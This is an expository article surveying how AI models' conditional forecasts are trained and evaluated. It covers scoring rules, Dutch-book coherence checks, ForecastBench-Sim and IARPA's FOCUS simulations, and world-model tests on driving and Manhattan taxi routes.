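Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models on questions without fixed options. One language model wrote up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles, with answers taken word for word from the text. A second model rejected unclear questions, chose the best one from each article and removed hints about the answer. This left 52,183 training questions about events up to April 2025. The same method produced the sample question of who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025.

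The trained model names one answer and gives a probability q that it is right. Part of its reward is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

If a model assigns probability q to an answer whose true probability is p, its expected reward is 2pq − q², which equals p² − (p − q)². The model maximizes this by naming the most likely answer and reporting q = p. Chandak and colleagues added a reward for accuracy because the Brier-style reward alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. The model also names only one answer, so a forecast that gives one candidate a 60% chance of getting a job doesn't show who else might get it.

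*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of training and testing environments, includes a prompt for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions scored with a proper scoring rule. As in the other two projects, the question describes an event and the reward depends on its outcome.

### What training teaches about other branches

None of these training methods uses void questions, and adding them wouldn't directly teach the model about untaken branches. If the bill fails, every answer to the question conditional on its passage gets the same reward c. The average reward is also c, so every advantage is c − c = 0 and the model doesn't change, even though it answered 0.8 and the correct forecast was 0.3.

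A model can still improve its forecasts about the bill by learning from other cases, because the same network answers every question and some of its training questions will concern places where similar bills passed. Forecasting energy use after a bill has passed in one state resembles making a conditional forecast before the vote in another. But after passage, the model can read news about the bill and other events around that time, whereas before the vote it is told only to assume that the bill passes and must infer what else would probably be true. Good performance on the first task may or may not carry over to the second.

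This account of how learning would spread between branches is an inference from the training method. No published study seems to have trained a model on resolved outcomes and then separately measured the accuracy of its conditional forecasts. Chandak and colleagues report that training made long-term forecasts much more consistent with each other, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

Training could also encourage habits that do badly in unusual branches. Only 27% of the events in Turtel and colleagues' training set happened, so leaning towards "no" usually improves a forecast's score. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, but many conditional questions start by assuming that the status quo has ended. Human experts who reviewed some of the Opus 4.6 agent's worst forecasts found that it sometimes relied too much on past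 frequencies after something had disrupted the process behind them. Those were ordinary questions, but the same mistake could be more common when the model has to imagine the disruption.

### Forecasts for branches that may never happen

Companies already sell the kind of forecasts that these benchmarks leave out. In FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios for OpenAI's IPO*, the company's tool predicts OpenAI's market value 90 days after its shares begin trading. The median forecast is $1.33 trillion if OpenAI first releases a model that leads most major AI benchmarks for four weeks, and $800 billion if it doesn't. FutureSearch gives the first scenario a 23% chance. At most one of the two medians can be compared with OpenAI's actual market value, and that comparison will rest on a single observation.

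FutureSearch has good evidence of its skill on other questions. When the company described its methods, its system ranked first among 163 bots in the summer Metaculus tournament. But that tournament had no conditional questions, so a customer who trusts the $1.33 trillion figure has to assume that skill at ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones.

The company's guide to conditional forecasts says that if the forecasts for the two branches are nearly the same, the condition doesn't affect the outcome, and calls this "a real finding". It might be, but a model that ignored the condition would produce the same output. To tell the difference, a customer would need outcomes from cases where the condition was met and cases where it wasn't, probably across many similar questions.

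In *WorldFork*, Wen and Gui present a 2026 forecasting system of the same name that turns a description of an event into a tree of possible futures. Each branch has a share of the total probability and a record of the assumptions behind it. The system then extracts a final forecast from the tree.

Wen and Gui tested it on 24 past events after hiding the outcomes. Branching lowered the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214 and improved the forecast on 17 of the 24 events. A coin toss for each event would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The companion paper, *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, calls the numbers descriptive evidence, partly because hiding the outcomes may not have prevented all leaks.

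Those scores grade one final probability per event, so errors within a tree can cancel out. In the insulation example, the correct tree gives the bill a 0.1 chance of passing, with a 0.3 chance of lower energy use if it passes and 0.2 if it fails, for an overall chance of 0.21. Another tree could give the bill a 0.5 chance, with 0.1 after passage and 0.32 after failure, and also give 0.21 overall. All three of its numbers are wrong, yet it would get the same grade as the correct tree. WorldFork does keep the numbers for each branch, so an evaluator could grade the forecast of the vote separately from the energy forecast that followed it.

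### How conditional forecasts avoid a grade

Even if benchmarks added conditional questions, many of the conditional forecasts people use would remain untested, for reasons that don't require a model to be deceptive.

A forecast can be graded only if someone keeps a record of it. Prophet Arena stores every forecast with its reasoning, and ForecastBench publishes its models' forecasts. FutureSearch has published a few conditional forecasts that outsiders could check later, but its guide doesn't describe a plan to score the ones it produces for customers. There seem to be no public figures on how many conditional forecasts from commercial tools or chatbots are saved in a form that an evaluator could use.

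A model may also give different answers in different sessions. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 38% of them, some runs put the probability above 50% and others below. They chose these questions partly because an earlier model's answers varied, so the share would probably be lower on ordinary questions. There seems to be no comparable measurement for conditional questions. If a model gives the bill's effect as 0.8 in one session and 0.3 in another, its user can later point to whichever looks better. Evaluators can prevent this by deciding in advance how many answers to collect and how to combine them. Turtel and colleagues, for example, collected five answers to each test question and scored them all.

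Some conditions are too vague to settle. One example in FutureSearch's guide asks when the US government will lift a restriction on an AI model, assuming the reason for it was a "genuine foreign access risk". The date will be easy to check, but officials may never agree on the reason, in which case nobody can say whether the condition was met. Even without conditions, clear questions are hard to write. Chandak and colleagues' filter rejected 60% of the questions written from news articles, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Benchmark designers can discard such questions, but a commercial tool may still answer them.

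Conditions can also be too unlikely to produce much evidence. If FutureSearch attached a condition with a 10% chance to each of its 1,907 questions, only about 190 would get a score. If scores varied as much as they do now, the margin of error when comparing two systems would grow from about 0.003 to 0.009, nearly as large as FutureSearch's 0.010 lead over the best single-model rival. With a 0.1% chance, only about two questions would get a score. Likelier conditions would produce more evidence, but little of it would concern the rare crises for which people may most want conditional forecasts.

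## Checking conditional forecasts against each other

An evaluator can check whether a conditional forecast is consistent with the forecaster's other probabilities, even if the condition is never met. If a model gives the insulation bill a 10% chance of passing, and energy use an 80% chance of falling if the bill passes, it should give an 8% chance that the bill passes and energy use falls. Anyone can check this as soon as the model answers, and the result still holds if the bill fails.

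Probabilities that fit together in this way are coherent. The traditional argument for coherence treats probabilities as prices for bets. Suppose someone gives both a statement and its negation a probability of 0.51, and will pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on either, meaning a bet that returns $1 if it wins. A bookmaker can sell them both bets for $1.02, and they will get back $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti introduced the word "incoherent" for degrees of belief that leave a person open to a Dutch book.

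### A profit that survives a void question

A Dutch book can include a bet on a conditional forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives P(A) = 0.4, P(B|A) = 0.5 and P(A and B) = 0.3. By the product rule, P(A and B) should equal P(A) × P(B|A), which is 0.2, so the forecaster has overpriced "A and B".

A trader can exploit this with three bets, each of which pays £1 per unit if it wins. The trader sells one unit of "A and B" for 30p, buys one unit of "B if A" for 50p, and buys half a unit of A for 20p. If A doesn't happen, the forecaster refunds the price of "B if A".

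| What happens | Sell "A and B" | Buy "B if A" | Buy half of A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.70 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| A but not B | +0.30 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Not A | +0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

If A fails, no outcome tests the 0.5. The trader still makes 10p, because they used the 0.5 to decide how much of A to buy. In general, a trader who buys P(B|A) units of A makes P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B|A) whatever happens. If that number is negative, the trader reverses all three bets.

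The profit proves that at least one of the three probabilities is wrong, but not which one. Raising P(B|A) to 0.75, raising P(A) to 0.6, or lowering P(A and B) to 0.2 would each remove the profit.

### Ten checks on language models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this idea to test AI forecasters with ten kinds of check. Seven of them don't involve conditions, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. The other three do:

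Product rule: P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B)

Three-event rule: P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) = P(A and B and C)

Expected evidence: P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

The expected-evidence rule is also called the law of total probability. In one example, A was the Democrats winning a majority in the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterms, and B was the space industry earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. The election has since voided one of the two conditional forecasts, but the check uses both.

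No real forecaster is perfectly coherent, so Paleka and colleagues measure how large each violation is. They imagine a market maker who starts from the forecaster's probabilities and changes the prices as a trader buys. A trader who moves a price from f to f′ earns ln f′ − ln f if the event happens and ln(1 − f′) − ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. On a void question the trader earns nothing. The size of the violation is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee. For the product rule it is

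−2 ln(√(xy) + √((1 − x)(1 − y)))

where x is P(A) × P(B|A) and y is P(A and B). This is zero when x and y are equal. With x = 0.2 and y = 0.3, as in the example above, it is about 0.013. Paleka and colleagues count anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure, which is roughly the violation from giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

The researchers tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. They used 242 questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 more that they generated from news articles. All of these questions had resolved between May and August 2024, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's coherence with its Brier score. The table gives the correlations for the three conditional checks, and how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each one.

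| Check | Correlation with Brier score (platforms) | Correlation with Brier score (news) | o1-mini failures (platforms) | o1-mini failures (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Three-event rule | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |

Forecasters that violated the product rule more tended to have worse Brier scores. General ability probably explains some of this, but a model's error rate on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, correlated less strongly (0.55 and 0.38) with its Brier score than its product-rule violations did.

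The expected-evidence check may have done worse because it is easy to pass without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes it. The same forecaster fails the product rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

These correlations are weaker evidence about conditional forecasts than they look. The sample was small, and the researchers left out forecasters that did worse than guessing 50%. The Brier scores also came from ordinary questions, so the results suggest that a model with coherent conditional forecasts is likely to be good at ordinary forecasting, but they don't show that its conditional forecasts are accurate.

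### Repairing the numbers

The prices that guarantee the trader a profit are coherent, so they could serve as better forecasts. In the example, P(A) changes from 0.4 to about 0.43, P(B|A) from 0.5 to about 0.57, and P(A and B) from 0.3 to about 0.25. Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that asks a model several related questions, adjusts the answers this way and returns the adjusted answer to the original question.

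They applied it to GPT-4o-mini. Four rounds of adjustment using the negation check reduced failures on that check from 43% to 9%, but the Brier score on news questions worsened from 0.185 to 0.201 and the average violation of the product rule doubled. Four rounds using expected evidence improved the Brier score to 0.173 and reduced the average product-rule violation by about a third. Overall, they found no reliable gain in accuracy. They tried only a few versions, partly because applying all ten checks to a depth of four would have cost about $2,500 per question.

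A repair worth a guaranteed profit doesn't reliably improve accuracy, because the guarantee covers only the total score for the whole group of questions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a known proof for the Brier score that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones improves their total score in every possible outcome. Suppose a model gives an event 80% and its opposite 40%. The nearest coherent pair is 70% and 30%. This change improves the total Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18 if the event happens, and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it doesn't. But if the event happens, the score for the first forecast alone worsens from 0.04 to 0.09. ArbitrageForecaster returns just one forecast from each group, so the guarantee doesn't apply to that forecast.

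The repair can also make correct forecasts wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives a 0.1 chance that the insulation bill passes and a 0.03 chance that it passes and energy use then falls. But it puts P(B|A), the chance that energy use falls if the bill passes, at 0.8 instead of 0.3. The trader's best prices are about 0.07, 0.05 and 0.70. The first two forecasts are now wrong, and the third has moved only a fifth of the way from 0.8 to 0.3.

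Developers can also train a model to be coherent. Dragonevskiy trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to answer factual questions while penalizing it for any profit that a trader could guarantee from its answers. In two of the first four runs, the model became coherent but inaccurate. This collapse took two forms, one with every probability at 50% and another with extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Adding a Brier penalty on questions with known answers largely fixed the problem. Eight of the next ten runs avoided a collapse, and average accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for models trained without the profit penalty. Developers training conditional forecasts this way would have no known answers for forecasts whose conditions never occur.

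### Tests on newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models with 365,100 queries about share prices. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges, 14 events in all. Each query went to a separate session, so a model couldn't see its other answers. A program then searched for the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, which guaranteed a trader about 1.1p for every £1 staked.

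The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, roughly a hundredfold difference. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence was also easier to measure. The researchers could confidently separate 101 of the 105 pairs of models by coherence, compared with 32 by Brier score. (Some of the models may have seen the share prices in training, which would affect their Brier scores.)

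Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence tenfold, while asking all 14 questions in one query almost eliminated it. A model that sees all the questions together can work out some answers from the others, so an evaluator who wants to know whether its conditional forecasts reflect a consistent view should ask for them separately.

Most of these questions weren't conditional, though some asked about joint events, such as two shares both rising. The conditional ones asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, assuming the company was still listed. On those, the trader's average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts was 0.007 to 0.008. Every bet in this set has the same condition, so if the company is no longer listed, they are all void and the trader gains nothing. To guarantee a profit in that case too, the trader also needs bets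 that don't depend on the condition.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. The researchers gave it 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, of which exactly one applied. They didn't ask conditional questions or questions about the future. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, the sum was off by 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers took them from the chances it gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word.

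But when each of the three labels had its own question, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. When Jev chose among the labels in a single question, the total was always 1. A tool that builds a tree of possible futures could have the same fault if it gets the probability of each branch from a separate question.

### Conditional forecasts with known answers

The best evidence on conditional forecasts comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who tested seven models on the law of total probability. In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model sees how accurate their past reports were. In separate sessions, it estimates the chance that the plant will close, the chance that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful, and the chance of closure if the Gazette is careful and if it is careless.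 The correct answers fit together:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash wrote the rules that generated the records and could therefore calculate the right answer both for the Gazette's kind of source and for the other kind.

The average gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other forecasts ranged from 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and a gap of 0.1 near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points. Some of the gap came from changes in wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both averaged 0.26, but GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed when Potash reworded the questions, while more of Gemini's persisted. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

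Within every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was below 0.1. Part of this is unavoidable, because two different answers to one question can't both be right. But the conditional forecasts were also less accurate when the gap was large. In the five models with at least 16 large gaps, their average error was about two to three and a half times as large as in the coherent cases.

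So a large gap is a useful sign that something is wrong, though it doesn't show what. When the gap was above 0.5, the answer implied by the other forecasts was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% for Haiku. Over all cases, it was closer between 39% and 49% of the time, depending on the model.

Potash also found two errors that came from confusing learning that something happened with making it happen. In a problem about batteries from two production lines, most of the batteries that technicians had charged slowly came from the older line, where slow charging worked better. DeepSeek V4-Pro had to estimate the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. It answered 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its own forecasts for each line implied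 the correct answer, 0.605. GLM made a similar mistake on the same problem.

### Before and after the news

A forecaster's updates can also be checked for coherence. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's current forecast with the average of the forecasts it predicts it will make after seeing new data. The two should be equal.

Suppose a model gives lower energy use a 21% chance today, but would raise this to 80% if the bill passed and lower it to 20% if the bill failed. If the bill has a 10% chance of passing, the average forecast after the vote is 26%. A trader could exploit the 5-point difference by betting both before and after the vote. Reason and colleagues' formula puts the largest guaranteed loss at 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8% of the forecaster's starting money.

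An evaluator could use this idea to test a conditional forecast without waiting for the vote. The evaluator would ask the AI in one session what will happen if the bill passes, and in another give it an invented news report that the bill has passed and ask what will happen next. The answers might differ even if the AI is consistent, because a news report usually contains more than the fact that the bill passed.

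Reason and colleagues tested statistical models that choose which data to collect next, not language models forecasting the news. Incoherence often changed which data the models chose, but how much harm those changes did depended mainly on how accurate the models were. The researchers therefore treat incoherence as a sign of a possible problem rather than proof of one.

### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can pass all these tests and still be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives P(A) = 0.4, P(B|A) = 0.9 and P(A and B) = 0.36. These forecasts satisfy the product rule exactly, even if the true P(B|A) is 0.5. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by precisely 150%. Dragonevskiy found a milder version of this problem in Qwen2.5-7B, which was almost perfectly coherent on most of the checks but nearly certain of most of its answers.

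The insulation model would also pass this check. Its forecasts of 0.08 for the bill passing and energy use falling, and 0.26 for energy use falling overall, contain the same mistake as its 0.8, so the numbers are consistent with each other.

The law of total probability can't always reveal that a forecaster has answered the wrong question. For example, a forecaster asked for the chance of lower energy use if a bill passes, and if it fails, might instead report the chance if a lobbyist forces each outcome, and give 0.21 in both cases. The correct conditional forecasts are 0.30 and 0.20, but the forecaster's answers still average to 0.21, the correct overall probability, so they pass the expected-evidence check.

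Correct forecasts of A and B separately may not help either. They restrict P(B|A) to the range

from (P(A) + P(B) − 1)/P(A) to P(B)/P(A)

or the part of it that lies between 0 and 1. If P(A) is 0.9 and P(B) is 0.21, P(B|A) must be between about 0.12 and 0.23. But if P(A) is only 0.1, any value from 0 to 1 is possible.

### Working out the forecast that nobody can grade

One more forecast is enough to settle the matter. Rearranging the law of total probability gives

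P(B|A) = [P(B) − (1 − P(A)) × P(B|not A)] / P(A)

If the bill fails, the evaluator can still grade all three forecasts on the right-hand side. With the correct values, the formula gives (0.21 − 0.9 × 0.2)/0.1 = 0.3. Someone who trusts those numbers could therefore reject the 0.8 even if the bill never passes.

Dividing by P(A) is a problem because it magnifies errors in the forecast of B. If that forecast is off by e, the implied P(B|A) is off by e/P(A). The next table shows the effect of a 0.02 error in each forecast when P(A) is 0.1.

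| Slip | Implied P(B\|A) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| P(B) is 0.23 instead of 0.21 | 0.50 |
| P(B\|not A) is 0.22 instead of 0.20 | 0.12 |
| P(A) is 0.12 instead of 0.10 | 0.28 |

An error of 0.02 in P(B) becomes an error of 0.2 in the calculated P(B|A). If the bill had only a 1% chance of passing, the same error would become 2, which is meaningless for a probability. Even rounding P(B) to the nearest percentage point could then shift the calculated P(B|A) by 0.5. The product rule has the same problem, because P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A) also divides by P(A).

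For the same reason, a large mistake about an unlikely branch produces only a small inconsistency. Suppose a model gets the other three forecasts right but puts P(B|A) at 0.8. The two sides of the expected-evidence rule then differ by only 0.05. Paleka and colleagues also measure incoherence in a second way, which allows for the noise in a forecaster that estimates each probability from 400 simulations of the world. The model scores 0.09 on this measure, below the failure threshold of 0.13. Even if it put P(B|A) at 1, it would score 0.12 and pass.

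The product rule is stricter here. If the model correctly gives P(A and B) = 0.03, a P(B|A) of 0.8 scores 0.013 on the arbitrage measure and narrowly fails. A P(B|A) of 0.7 scores 0.009 and passes, although it is 40 percentage points too high. An evaluator could lower the threshold, but would then fail more forecasters for random variation in their answers.

An evaluator also needs a reason to trust the three forecasts in the formula. One outcome can't show whether P(B) is right to within 0.02. Reducing the typical sampling error to that level would take about 400 similar bills, of which about 40 would pass. The evaluator could then check P(B|A) directly against what followed those 40. Putting the observed frequencies from all 400 bills into the formula gives exactly the same answer as looking at the 40 alone. If none of the bills passed, the formula would require dividing by zero.

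## Experiments that run the other branch

Researchers can use a computer simulation to produce outcomes from the branch that never happened, which consistency checks can't supply. They save the state of the simulated world, change one thing, run the simulation again from that point and compare the result with what a forecaster expected.

### IARPA's what-if tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, used simulations in a programme called FOCUS. Analysts who review an intelligence failure often conclude that different methods would have prevented it. IARPA's programme description, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, explains that such lessons depend on claims about what would have happened otherwise, and that researchers had rarely measured the accuracy of those claims.

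The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who took part in FOCUS, gives the end of the Cold War as an example in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. American conservatives credit Ronald Reagan with the fall of the Soviet Union, while liberals say its economy would have collapsed anyway. Nobody can check either view, because both depend on what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election.

IARPA therefore turned to the video game Civilization V, in which rival civilizations grow, trade and fight. Tetlock says the game, like the real world, is complex and depends on chance, and its early events shape later ones. But in the game, researchers can check what-if forecasts, such as whether the Incas and the Swedes would have gone to war.

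IARPA says hundreds of people made forecasts for the programme. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that they included some of the superforecasters from Tetlock's earlier tournaments, who formed a new team with him and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum* describes another project, worth $4.5 million, that aimed to stop analysts from thinking only about the sequence of events that occurred.

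Widmer, Summerville and colleagues report results from one FOCUS competition in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. The competition used five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi. After four hours of training, participants worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days. Each team answered six questions about each of three what-if scenarios. Members studied what had happened in the original game, listed at least five factors that could affect the outcome, and divided their probability among several possible answers. They then discussed their reasoning and revised their forecasts.

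Of the methods tested for combining the three members' forecasts, the best included each person's first forecast as well as the final one. It improved the team's score by 0.0066 compared with an unweighted average. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about factual outcomes made the score worse by 0.0019. This hints that people who are good at judging what happened may not be especially good at judging what would have happened. But the differences are tiny, and the results don't include margins of error or the teams' overall scores.

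FOCUS participants also knew how the original game had gone. They were answering backward-looking questions, like what would have happened if the failed insulation bill had passed. A model that gives conditional forecasts before the vote has less information.

### ForecastBench-Sim

In ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues ask the questions in advance. They built it on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, with computer-controlled players. They stop each game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a world report of the game so far. A typical report has about 300 lines of text and six maps. It covers each civilization's cities, money, technologies and army, how these have changed, and events such as the founding of a city. The forecaster can't search the web.

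In one game, a civilization called the Komi had 19 cities and 261 gold at turn 60. One question is whether it will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and another is how many it will have. The game continues without the forecaster seeing it, so the answers are available immediately.

The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones from 11 games, about outcomes 30 to 210 turns ahead. For each numerical question, the forecaster gives five values, such as a number of cities it thinks has a 10% chance of being too high. The score for these questions extends the Brier score to quantities, and lower is again better.

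Lee and colleagues report full results for nine models, all since overtaken by newer ones. The models' average Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. Across the nine models, the average was 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, so on the longest questions the models did worse on average than always saying 50%.

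Misreading the reports doesn't explain these errors. When the researchers asked about facts stated in the report, all nine models scored below 0.032 on yes-or-no questions. The game is also hard for people. Ten volunteers answered 24 numerical questions in a pilot, and their average forecast did no better than dividing the probability equally among the possible answers.

The simulation can also produce many examples of disasters that would be rare in real data. In a related analysis, a model forecast a civilization's treasury, including a value that it estimated the treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. For the most distant forecasts, the treasury fell below that value about half the time. The model had greatly underestimated the chance of financial collapse, and an evaluator with one history and few crises might never have discovered this.

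### Changing the game and playing on

To grade a conditional forecast, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, edit it and let it continue. They tried making a civilization a republic and, separately, giving it 500 gold, nearly twice what the Komi had. The forecaster predicts what will happen with the change, and they compare that prediction with what happens in the edited game.

Experiments that edit a saved game grade forecasts of what happens if someone intervenes, which can differ from what to expect on learning that the same thing has happened. Civilizations in Freeciv normally become republics after discovering the necessary technology. Learning that a civilization has become a republic therefore suggests that its technology has advanced, but making it a republic by editing the saved game doesn't advance its technology. Lee and colleagues say they could grade forecasts based on learning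 that a condition holds by collecting many games and looking at those in which it arose naturally. They haven't released that part of the benchmark.

They measured whether the models used the information about the change. For each question, they compared a model's ordinary forecast with its conditional forecast and checked which was closer to the result in the edited game. Suppose a model gives the Komi a 40% chance of having more than 25 cities, and a 60% chance if they become a republic. If the Komi pass 25 in the edited game, the Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.16, a gain of 0.20.

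All nine models gained on average from both changes, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The conditions therefore improved the forecasts, but the forecasts may still have been poor. A model whose ordinary forecasts scored 0.30 on the edited games could gain 0.05 and still do no better than always forecasting 50%.

A separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 gives more reason for caution. The model's Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions, 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the republic condition. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition, not just to the word "if". But 0.360 is much worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Lee and colleagues don't specify whether they scored these forecasts against the edited games or the original ones. If they used the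 edited games, either Opus was badly wrong about the effects of becoming a republic or those games were much harder to predict. If they used the original games, the forecasts were bound to look worse because they were about a different world.

The study also leaves open whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones. Finding out would require ranking the models on each kind of question and comparing the rankings. Nine models are too few for a precise answer, since even a rank correlation of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues describe the conditional part of the benchmark as a demonstration, not a full test.

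They also propose running each game many times with different random events, so that evaluators can compare a forecast with a frequency instead of a single outcome. If someone could rerun the insulation example 100 times with the bill passing, energy use would fall in about 30 of the runs, give or take nine. Evaluators could then confidently reject the forecast of 0.8, which they couldn't do after a single run.

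### Replaying the same drive

A simulator can also show what would have happened in one particular case, which no ordinary experiment can do. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA driving simulator to test models that generate video of what a car's camera will record.

Suppose a car is approaching a junction when another car pulls out of a side street. The researchers replay the same scene but make the first car accelerate, slow down or stop. The second car still pulls out, and the replay shows what the camera would have recorded. They then make a third video with the new driving but without the second car pulling out.

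The models receive the first 1.5 seconds of video and generate the next second. The main score measures whether the generated video looks more like the true replay or the version without the event. The score is 1 if the video is identical to the true replay, 0 if it is identical to the version without the event, and 0.5 if it is equally similar to both.

Zhang and colleagues tested two models on 186 cases. Given only the opening footage and the car's new path, Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31. Their videos looked realistic but tended to leave out the event or put it in the wrong place. When the researchers then gave the models footage of what had happened in the original drive, adjusted to the car's new position, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Pasting the adjusted footage into the models' original videos raised the scores to 0.68 and 0.67, so most of the improvement came from the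 footage itself.

The low scores don't prove that the models are bad at conditional forecasting. If nothing in the first 1.5 seconds shows that a car is waiting in the side street, a video without that car may be a reasonable forecast. It is a bad answer to the backward-looking question because anyone asking it already knows that the car pulled out. Similarly, an evaluator shouldn't grade a forecast made before the insulation vote as if the forecaster knew what would happen to energy prices afterwards.

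In these tests, the other vehicles follow fixed scripts and don't react to the first car. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for about a second, since human drivers need that long to respond. The same assumption would be a poor one for a bill, because energy companies, voters and later legislatures would react to its passage.

Evaluators who can't replay events sometimes grade the reasoning instead. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each answer stayed true to the premise, explained the important causes and connected them properly. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62%. These grades can expose gaps in an argument, but a clear and well-connected account of a world without smartphones could still be wrong.

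### Good directions until the first detour

A taxi experiment shows how a model can perform almost perfectly on familiar paths and fail as soon as it leaves them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to give turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan. The models learned from routes, without a map. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "southwest".

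One model learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points. On new pairs, 99% of its routes were valid, and 97% were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen move with a random legal one that still left the destination reachable. They did the same with a model trained on routes that wandered at random.

| Chance of a forced move at each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random routes |
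|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The training data for the shortest-route model averaged about 40 moves and labels per route. With a 1% chance of a forced detour at each move, about a third of routes that long would have at least one. Since 31% of the routes failed, a single detour seems to have been enough to ruin most routes that had one.

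The random-route model was larger and had more training data, but size alone doesn't explain its advantage. An equally large model trained on slightly varied shortest routes produced valid directions only 3% of the time when the chance of a forced move was 10%. Training on random routes had taught the random-route model what to do in places that efficient routes seldom reach.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-route model's directions. The map contained impossible streets, including some that would have had to pass above others. They concluded that even this model had not learned the real layout of Manhattan.

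Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute that conclusion. They could identify the random-route model's current location from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the model's internal record of its location, its next move usually changed to suit the new location. They argue that the model had learned an accurate map but sometimes lost track of its position on long, unusual trips. In a harder test with frequent detours, strengthening that internal record raised the model's success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%.

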